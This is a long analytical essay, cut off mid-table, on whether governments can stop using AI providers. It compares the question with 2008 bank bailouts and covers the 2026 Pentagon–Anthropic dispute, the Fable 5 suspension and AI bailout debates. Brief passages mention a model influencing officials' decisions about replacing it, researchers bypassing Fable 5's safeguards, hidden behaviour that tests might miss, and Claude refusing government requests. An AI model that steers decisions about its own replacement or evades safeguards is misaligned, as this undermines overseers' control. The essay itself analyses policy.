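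The part of the argument most relevant to withdrawal is called anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a machine to take over a job, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for the training, so human skills decline before the machine can fully replace them. Swapping one model for another might take weeks, but training a new generation of tax inspectors or case workers takes years. On this view, a government could lose the ability to do the work without AI even if no minister decided to give it up.

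*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind implicitly assume that AI progress will never be interrupted. The objection is strong against the claim about taxes, which depends on AI doing most of the economy's work. It is weaker against the claim about skills, because students and employers act on their expectations, which could be wrong. If progress stalled after a decade in which nobody trained as a case worker, the state would lack both good enough machines and enough trained people.

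A bigger weakness is that the whole argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure officials' skills. Governments can also resist the trend once they notice it. They already pay for people they hope not to need, such as army reservists, and could keep a trained team in each critical office. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such local fixes would together be enough, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the wider process.

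Banks are the least useful comparison when governments rely on AI to do their own work. Governments in 2008 depended on banks for payments and credit, but they did not use RBS to write their laws or assess benefit claims. Their supervisors and lawyers could still draw up a rescue in a few days.

### Nobody runs on an AI company

An AI provider's customers have no deposits to withdraw, so they have no reason to race one another to leave as a bank's depositors do. Apart from any prepaid credit, someone who leaves in the first hour is no better off than someone who leaves in the third week. Their leaving does not harm those who stay, and may free up computing power.

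Investors can still abandon a provider, and some AI companies need new money almost as regularly as RBS did. Zitron cites Harvey, which makes an AI tool for lawyers. It raised money in February, June and December 2025 and again in early 2026, while bringing in only about $190 million a year from customers. He thinks that missing even one of those rounds would have killed it. But unlike HBOS, which had hours to find a buyer, a company that raises money every few months has months to find one.

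A provider's main product, its trained model, can also outlive the company. The model is a set of files, and a new owner with those files, the surrounding software, enough chips and some of the engineers can keep it running for the same customers. A failed bank is harder to transfer, because a buyer takes on its bad loans along with its deposits. Transferring a model would not be automatic, because creditors might fight over the files and the engineers might leave. Still, the possibility gives governments a reason to consider rescuing the system instead of the company.

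However, a new owner helps only if the trouble is financial. If a government wants to withdraw a model because it is unsafe, selling the files to someone else does not remove the danger, so the government needs a different model or people who can do the work.

### What would have to be true

The two sides disagree more about facts that few people have checked than about principles. The table lists the conditions each side relies on and the evidence that would help decide between them.

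| | Governments are bound if | Governments are free if | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a substitute | Switching takes longer than the service can be down | An approved backup is ready, with computing power to run it | Drills in which an agency turns its main model off |
| Spread of failures | Many critical services share one model or one cloud, or their models share faults | Faults stay with one model and its users can leave | Records of which services fail in the same outage |
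| Human skills | Nobody is left who can do the task or judge the result | Trained staff still do some of the work by hand | Counts of staff who could take over, and how long they would need |
| Debt | Banks and insurers hold large AI loans | Losses fall mainly on shareholders | Lenders' reports of what they are owed |

The first condition depends heavily on the task. A passport office could go without its AI system for two weeks and build up a backlog. A payment company might need its fraud-checking system back within minutes. If both used the same provider and needed 30 days to approve a new model, a sudden loss would be awkward for the passport office but disastrous for the payment company. A provider can therefore be hard for one customer to replace and easy for another, so its size is a poor guide to its power.

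Regulators do not yet know how long switching takes. In 2025 the FSB suggested that they estimate the time and cost, but it found little sign that any were studying substitutes in depth.

Some researchers would copy the rules for banks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points to the FSB's list of global banks, which groups them by importance. Banks in higher categories must hold more capital, and the highest category is deliberately left empty to deter any bank from growing into it. AI companies could similarly face duties that rise with their importance. This would discourage excessive size. But capital only absorbs losses, so it would not help a hospital whose AI provider was solvent and had lost access to its data centre.

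### The provider is the one that bargains

In October 2008 the banks' managers bargained with governments. Their counterparts today are the managers of AI providers, who decide whether to accept a government's terms, go to court or withdraw the service, and whose owners lose money if they misjudge. A model has no revenue and signs no contracts, however much officials rely on it. It may still influence officials if they ask it for advice on whether to replace it, but that influence is very different from HSBC's power to refuse a government's terms.

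Culpepper and Reinke's theory of outside options can apply to AI providers. They would expect a provider to resist a government that controls only a small part of its business. An American provider needs permits, electricity and favourable copyright law at home, as Leicht stresses, so it would find the US government harder to defy than the British government. A small country that has built its public services on the same provider's model has much less leverage over it.

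The government's bargaining position depends on how many suppliers it has kept. According to Zhang, the US Department of Defense has worked with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It can tell any of them that three others are available, which Darling could not say to RBS. That would be little help if all four refused the same condition, or if the department had so far approved only one company's system for the job.

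## Two US orders in 2026 that took AI systems out of use

The US Department of Defense was close to that position at the start of 2026. It had agreements with four AI providers, but for classified work it relied almost entirely on Claude, Anthropic's model. In February it fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, and the government ordered the model's removal, which tested whether a state could stop using an AI system that its own staff relied on. In June an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for customers worldwide, including people in countries that had no say in the decision.

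### The terms that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

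Staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Palantir, a data company, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of its Maven Smart System, which supplies the armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The military also used Claude in the war with Iran. It reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

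In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated how much AI could learn from people's data. These limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of blocking uses it objected to.

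The department objected on principle to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. It also worried about how exceptions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and technology, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed one.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other suppliers to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these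 threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Hegseth was at first trying to restructure the arrangement by changing its terms. He turned to withdrawal after Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### February or March?

Sources date the designation differently because the government acted in several steps. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) places it in February, while Military Times gives 3 March. The dates below come from the California court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which summarises a parallel case in Washington.

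| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some, including the Defense Department, six months. Hegseth announced the designation on social media. |
| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal designation. |
| 4 March | Anthropic received the letter. |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. |
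| 26 March | A federal court in California blocked the February orders and one designation. |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. |
| 27 August | The California court ruled for Anthropic. |
| 25 September | The Washington court ruled for the government. |

Hegseth's February announcement went much further than the document he signed in March. He barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that night. The law he cited lets him exclude a supplier only from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command, so it does not let him stop a contractor from using Claude for payroll.

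The two sides were still negotiating after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The designation may therefore have been partly meant to pressure Anthropic. That would fit the judge's view that the government might have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public.

### How long it took to remove Claude

Civilian agencies removed Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, after the president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives. The speed suggests that most civilian uses were not critical, though some agencies may have accepted disruption to critical ones. The California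 court's order of 26 March blocked the ban.

The military could not stop using Claude quickly. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites press reports that it used Claude in the war with Iran after Trump had ordered the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition. The government was calling Anthropic a risk to national security while depending on it to supply the armed forces during a war. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had already offered to help with a handover.

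Any replacement model also needed approval for classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. If that work had started in March 2026, it would have finished between March and September 2027. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building automated tasks with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Others obeyed the order and went back to searching some data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

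At first there were few alternatives to Claude. xAI had recently agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, on classified systems, but people who spoke to Axios doubted it was an equal substitute, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It later had to amend the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he should not have rushed.

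The transition still went much faster than Saunders had predicted. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Michael said that it was about 90 per cent complete and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had missed its 180-day deadline of 1 September, though that deadline may no longer have applied after the March court order.

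Several things may explain why the estimate was too long. Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas Palantir could keep Maven and change only the model inside it. The department was at war and may have put the work ahead of everything else. Officials may also have shortened the security checks, which would have saved time but added risks that outsiders cannot measure. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had strong reasons to present the change as a success.

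He also said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth's February claim that he had many suppliers to choose from was therefore true of the market but not yet of the department's classified systems.

### Has the department really stopped?

In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). But on 26 October Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

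The official statement is more convincing on whether use had ended, because the two reports that Toh and Mullins link to as evidence of the struggle date from March. Their doubt that the replacements are good enough is harder to dismiss, because the only favourable assessment comes from the official who oversaw the change.

Michael's later answer was narrower than the spokesperson's. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That leaves room for other uses. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities, in April, and Michael said in May that the government was handling Mythos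 as a separate matter. The department has probably stopped using Claude in combat and in its main classified systems, but it may still be using some Anthropic products.

The phase-out is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a model it relies on in well under a year, even during a war. It is much weaker evidence that a government could do without AI, because the department moved the work to other models. The only sign of what doing without AI would involve comes from the staff who returned to Excel, a change one official called wasteful. The department's supplier was also unusually cooperative. Amodei had offered to help with the handover, and Anthropic could not have switched off the copies of Claude on the department's systems anyway. The department had six months to make the change, which a government cut off by its provider without warning would not have.

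### What the courts decided

The two courts were reviewing designations made under different laws. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

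But her March injunction left the department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means, and in August she wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic was challenging the extra penalties, especially the attempt to frighten away its private customers.

The appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but it gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

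At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth about such an unpredictable technology. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called his decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting.

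The judges differed partly over what control a provider keeps after delivering a model. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a copy of Claude on the department's systems, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

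Each view describes a real kind of dependence. A department that holds its own copy of a model is protected from a sudden loss of service, but it depends on the provider for the next version, and an old copy soon falls behind competing models. The government can reduce this risk by testing new versions, though tests may miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic intended to hide any such behaviour.

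Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling blocks the broader ban.

### Anthropic compared with HSBC

Anthropic's refusal resembles HSBC's refusal of state capital in 2008. Culpepper and Reinke's article came out twelve years before the dispute, so the comparison is an inference from their theory, not one of their findings.

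In their account, HSBC could refuse because it had a good outside option, earning most of its revenue beyond the British government's reach. Anthropic seemed to depend even less on its Pentagon contract. It was worth up to $200 million, against annual revenue of $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Spread over two years, that is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of revenue, compared with the 22 per cent HSBC earned in Britain. The publicity also seems to have made Anthropic more popular. The company told Fortune that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban, though many of them may never pay.

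But the US government could threaten much more than the contract. Anthropic is an American company, like Wells Fargo and unlike HSBC. Hegseth's designation resembled Paulson's threat to have Wells Fargo declared short of capital, because an official label would make Anthropic's customers afraid to deal with it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation. The company told the court that it could lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

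An illustrative loss of $3 billion would be about 21 per cent of $14 billion, close to the share of revenue that HSBC earned in Britain, and thirty times the yearly value of the contract. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, since it was trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, but the contract's value still greatly understates what the company was risking.

| | Wells Fargo, 2008 | HSBC, 2008 | Anthropic, 2026 |
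|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | The bank to take state capital | The bank to take state capital | Claude for all lawful uses |
| Direct exposure | All its revenue earned at home | 22% of its revenue earned at home | About 0.7% of revenue from the contract |
| Threat or penalty | Regulator to declare it short of capital | Later treatment by British regulators | Designation, and a ban on dealings with contractors |
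| Response | Accepted | Threatened to sue | Refused, then sued |
| Result | State became a shareholder | Government let banks raise capital privately | Government replaced Claude; Anthropic kept its limits |

Anthropic could hold out where Wells Fargo did not partly because it had more time. Wells Fargo still had to raise the money to buy Wachovia, whereas Anthropic could keep selling to other customers while it went to court, and it won an injunction against the broadest measures within a month. Hegseth had also helped Anthropic's case by attacking the company's opinions in public, whereas Paulson made his threat in a closed meeting. Anthropic had reasons besides money to refuse, since it said that giving up the two limits would contradict its values. A theory about outside options can explain a firm's ability to refuse but does not account for such motives.

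The British government had to change its plan when HSBC refused, but Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. An official told Axios that those suppliers' models were "just behind" for specialised government work, so an abrupt switch would be difficult. But neither side had to give in, because the department could manage with the other models given time, and Anthropic could manage without the contract. Other providers accepted the department's terms, and Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion while still designated a risk.

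### Switching off Fable 5

The February dispute concerned what the government, as a customer, could make Anthropic accept. In June the government instead used its legal power over exports, and Anthropic obeyed the same night.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The model shares its underlying system with Mythos 5, which the company offers only to approved cyber defenders and research partners, but has extra safeguards for public use. According to AM.ee, an Estonian technology site, Anthropic received a government directive at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

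The order restricted only some users and did not mention Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone worldwide (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the results did not draw on the model's advanced hacking abilities and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could have produced them. It also warned that the same standard could stop every new model in the industry. Anthropic wanted its product back, so its account is not a neutral judgement of the danger.

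In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions fell back to an older model, either the user's default or Claude Opus 4.8, and sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Developers had a harder time, because requests their software sent to Fable 5 failed, and Anthropic advised them to switch to another model. Customers whose software named only Fable 5 had to change it, but those whose software could choose a backup automatically would hardly have noticed.

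The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations, according to The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the order. Until 7 July, paying customers on most plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance, and after that they had to buy credits. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to return later.

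Anthropic added a new safeguard, which also flags some legitimate programming requests. It promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on how to judge and respond to future attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also said it was willing to show the government new models before release. It is unclear whether the government demanded these steps or Anthropic offered them, so they may not all have been conditions of Fable 5's return.

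Anthropic complied quickly, which limits the comparison with HSBC. A firm that depends little on a government's contracts is still subject to its laws. Anthropic was also able to withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran in data centres controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. The company could not have done the same with the copies of Claude that the Defense Department held on its own systems.

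The suspension was in most other ways an easy test of withdrawing an AI system. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt an important service around it, and many subscribers were still in a free trial due to end on 22 June. All other Claude models and those of Anthropic's competitors still worked. The test would have been much harder if the order had covered a model that hospitals had used for a year, or all of Anthropic's models at once.

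### Britain's lost access

Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. AM.ee reports that he raised technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run important technology without another state's permission, and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

More chips would not have kept Fable 5 running in Britain. Even if Anthropic had installed a copy in a British data centre, the order would have barred foreign nationals from using it. The chips would be more useful for running an open-weight model, or a British model if someone developed one that was good enough.

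Britain was also in a weaker position than it had been with HSBC in 2008. HSBC was based in London, and British officials could at least negotiate with it, though they did not get their way. In June 2026 the decision lay with the US Commerce Department and Anthropic, the company it regulated, and Britain could do little except ask them to restore access to Fable 5. Refusing to buy from Anthropic in future would have put pressure only on the company, which already wanted to bring the model back. British customers had to wait until the US government was satisfied.

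## What would happen if a major AI company failed

Anthropic could obey the June order without endangering its survival, and it had Fable 5 back on sale within three weeks. But if a provider ran out of money, governments might want to keep using its model even though the company could no longer pay for the computers to run it. They could put public money into the company, find someone else to run the model, or leave everything to a bankruptcy court.

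Some AI companies are at greater financial risk than others. Mukunda, in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had an operating loss of roughly $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion. It had also committed to $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. Anthropic looks much safer. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that it had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments in June 2026. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, and many customers can leave at any time.

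The companies that build data centres and rent them out may fail before any model maker does. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, reports that one such company, CoreWeave, has about $50 billion of debt, and that insuring $100 of it against default recently cost about $13 a year. If lenders expected to recover 40 per cent after a default, that would imply about a 22 per cent chance of default each year, although part of the price compensates the seller for taking the risk. Horowitz is a conservative columnist who opposes bailouts, so he has reason to choose alarming numbers. He also cites the International Monetary Fund, which counted fourteen AI deals since 2023 involving about $650 billion of debt. If a customer as big as OpenAI stopped paying, the lenders behind those deals might be the first to ask for help.

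### From a "backstop" to a public stake

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance the chips OpenAI needed. With a guarantee, lenders would charge less interest and lend a larger share of the chips' cost. She withdrew the remark within hours. Altman then said that governments should not guarantee or bail out AI companies, and that if OpenAI's bets went wrong "the market, not the government, will deal with it". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

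Sacks's argument relies on there being other companies to turn to, so it works as long as only one is in trouble. He seemed more worried about the industry as a whole. Later that month he warned that AI investment was driving much of the country's growth and that the country could not "afford to go backwards". The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* now quotes that phrase against him.

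OpenAI had meanwhile asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, according to a letter quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. This does not flatly contradict Altman, because OpenAI wanted the money for manufacturers of the equipment that data centres need. A guarantee for a company that makes electrical transformers does not repay OpenAI's lenders, but it lowers OpenAI's costs and makes public money depend on continued growth in demand for AI.

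By the summer of 2026 the talks had moved on to public ownership. The Decoder reported that Altman had first raised the idea in 2025, the same year he rejected guarantees. OpenAI would give the government shares for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay American citizens. According to the news service SAN, the proposed stake was 5 per cent, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute the same share. None had publicly agreed, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

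Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal by late November. President Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A stake in OpenAI would add to the 43 deals since January 2025 that gave the government shares or warrants, at a cost of around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

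### Does a stake share the gains or bind the state?

The argument for a government stake is that taxpayers already support these companies and should profit if they succeed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to defend the purchase of almost 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025. The government would pay nothing for OpenAI's shares, whereas it paid $8.9 billion for Intel's, which were worth about $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion.

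Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks the gift is a way for OpenAI to buy insurance before it needs it. The government, which decides which models OpenAI may release, would also become an owner with an interest in the company's share price. In an election year, politicians would be under pressure to keep that price up. He points out that a government loan programme backed both Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that collapsed, and Tesla, which became one of the world's most valuable companies, but that only Solyndra mattered politically.

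Owners might find such insurance cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on its own and would be worth nothing if it failed. Owners who gave away 5 per cent of the shares would break even if the gift raised the chance of survival to just over 84 per cent, because 95 per cent of 84.2 is 80. Even without a government promise, it would be enough for investors to think a rescue slightly more likely and so lend on easier terms.

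The government would have little financial reason to protect its stake. If OpenAI had lost four-fifths of its value, the government's 5 per cent would be worth about $8.5 billion, and nobody would spend $50 billion of public money just to save that. The pressure for a rescue would come from voters who had been getting payments from the fund and wanted them to continue. Direct payments to citizens, which make the plan attractive, would also make it harder to let the company fail.

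Altman's wider plan would tie the government less closely to OpenAI than a stake in that company alone would. If a fund held 5 per cent of every large developer and OpenAI collapsed, its customers would move to rivals that the fund also partly owned. But Mukunda argues that a government with shares in every AI company has a reason to favour the industry over all others. He makes this argument against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time tax, which the largest AI companies would pay by handing over half their shares, along with votes and board seats.

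A company can also share gains without making the state an owner. Anthropic has issued just under 5 per cent of its shares to its own public benefit subsidiary. A government would lose nothing if those shares fell, but Anthropic, rather than Congress, decides who benefits.

### How the terms compare with the 2008 warrants

The nine American banks gave the government warrants in return for capital. OpenAI's offer differs from that deal and from the government's 2025 purchases in what the state would pay and how it could exit.

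| | Nine banks, 2008 | Intel, 2025 | MP Materials (rare-earth mining), 2025 | OpenAI proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government pays | $125bn | $8.9bn | $400m | Nothing |
| What it gets | Non-voting preference shares and ten-year warrants | Ordinary shares, and a right to buy 5% more if Intel gives up control of its chip factories | Preference shares that it can convert into ordinary ones, and a ten-year warrant | 5% of the company |
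| How the stake ends | Bank buys the shares back | No exit plan | No exit plan | No terms yet |

A government that holds warrants in a company gains if the company recovers but has little to lose if it collapses. Suppose the government holds either $100 of shares or a warrant to buy $100 of shares at today's price. If the price doubles, the shares and the warrant each gain $100. If the price halves twice, the second fall takes another $25 off the shares but almost nothing off the warrant, because the right to buy at $100 was already worth little. A government that owns shares therefore has more reason to step in when the company is in trouble.

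The timing also differs. In 2008 the Treasury took warrants as payment for a risk it was taking at the time, and they raised about 5 cents per dollar invested in the three strongest banks. OpenAI would hand over its shares before any rescue, without settling what the government could demand if one came. The government would still have to negotiate over dividends, management and control with a company that expected help. An agreement that set those terms now would protect taxpayers better than a gift of shares.

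### The campaign against a bailout

Opposition to rescuing AI companies comes from both left and right. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Barack Obama's administration suffered because voters thought it had saved the bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. They want Democrats to refuse an AI bailout. Horowitz recalls that the 2008 bailouts helped create the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and warns Republicans against repeating them. Both sides expect voters to punish a rescue, which supports Leicht's doubt that one would happen.

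Some critics say a bailout of AI companies has already begun. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists public investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which use cash and guarantees, and covert ones, which help a struggling business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert because it would make data centres easier to build and power. They add that on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

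These critics are right that a government can take on much of an industry's risk without paying it directly. But AI Now itself defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft is in no danger of collapsing. Most of the items on the list are subsidies and deserve scrutiny as subsidies. Calling them bailouts makes it harder to notice when a real bailout starts.

Campaigners mainly ask politicians to promise not to bail out AI companies. The People United, a political action committee, wants that pledge from members of Congress. On 20 November, as technology shares fell the day after Anthropic's listing, Jeff Hauser, who runs the watchdog group the Revolving Door Project, asked lawmakers to go on record, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. His message for the industry was "not one dollar more".

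A pledge of this kind usefully makes a rescue politically harder, but it would not change the situation a government faced when a company was failing. Paulson told bankers that there would be no public money for Lehman, and within days the government was rescuing AIG. In Jensen's version of the game of chicken, a state that always does better by paying can't make anyone believe that it will refuse. The pledge would be more convincing if the government had some other way to keep essential services running.

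### Who would set the terms

Culpepper and Reinke's theory suggests looking at the share of a company's revenue that comes from the country making a demand of it. Anthropic is the only large independent developer to have published something close to that figure. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That puts it between BNP Paribas, at 47 per cent, and JP Morgan, at 75, both of which took state capital in 2008. Using the invented costs that fitted the five banks, refusing the US government would cost Anthropic about 6.6 per cent of its value and accepting would cost 4, so we would expect it to accept. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and obeyed the export order in June, so the home share is at best a rough guide.

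Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. There is no comparable breakdown of OpenAI's revenue. Alphabet earns about half its revenue in the United States but does not separate out what Gemini earns there. Even Anthropic's prospectus gives little detail on individual countries, and IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* found nothing specific in it about customers in India.

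A country whose citizens use Claude a great deal may still supply little of Anthropic's income. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million of its $4.6 billion revenue that year. Most of the rest came from customers who paid according to how much they used, many of them American businesses.

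Any one foreign country accounts for only a small share of a provider's sales. Customers outside the United States together bought about $1.6 billion of Anthropic's services in 2025. If Britain supplied 5 per cent of a provider's profits, and accepting a British demand would cost the provider 4 per cent of its value, Britain would have to threaten four-fifths of the profits made there, which is close to a ban. If the European Union made the same demand and supplied 20 per cent of profits, it would need to threaten only a fifth of them. Governments whose providers are all foreign therefore have a strong reason to bargain together.

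All this applies to a healthy company. A provider about to run out of cash would, like RBS, have no alternative to a rescue, and the government that supplied the money would set the terms. For an American provider, that would almost certainly be the United States. Other countries would have to hope that the rescue covered their users too.

When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the Icelandic government moved domestic deposits into a new state-owned bank but left the savings of British and Dutch customers of Icesave, Landsbanki's online service, in the old one. Britain repaid its savers itself and froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. An administrator running an AI model with too little money for computing would also have to choose whom to serve, and the June order had already distinguished between Americans and foreigners.

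Britain had the money to compensate savers, but money would not replace a lost AI model. Depending less on one foreign provider is better protection. Mukunda reports that France's domestic intelligence service moved in June 2026 to replace the American company Palantir with a French one. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that a country could not rely on a partner capable of "turning off the access tap".

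A government stake in a provider could speed this up, since foreign governments would see the company as an arm of the American state. If Anthropic lost half its foreign sales, the American share of its revenue would rise from 67 to 80 per cent, and the company would find it even harder to refuse its own government.

### A bank resolution, step by step

If no government paid to rescue it, a failing American AI provider would probably enter Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Chapter 11 includes some of the tools that authorities use on a failing bank. The table lists the steps of a bank resolution, their nearest AI equivalents and the US law that applies.

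| Step for a bank | Equivalent for an AI provider | Legal basis now |
|---|---|---|
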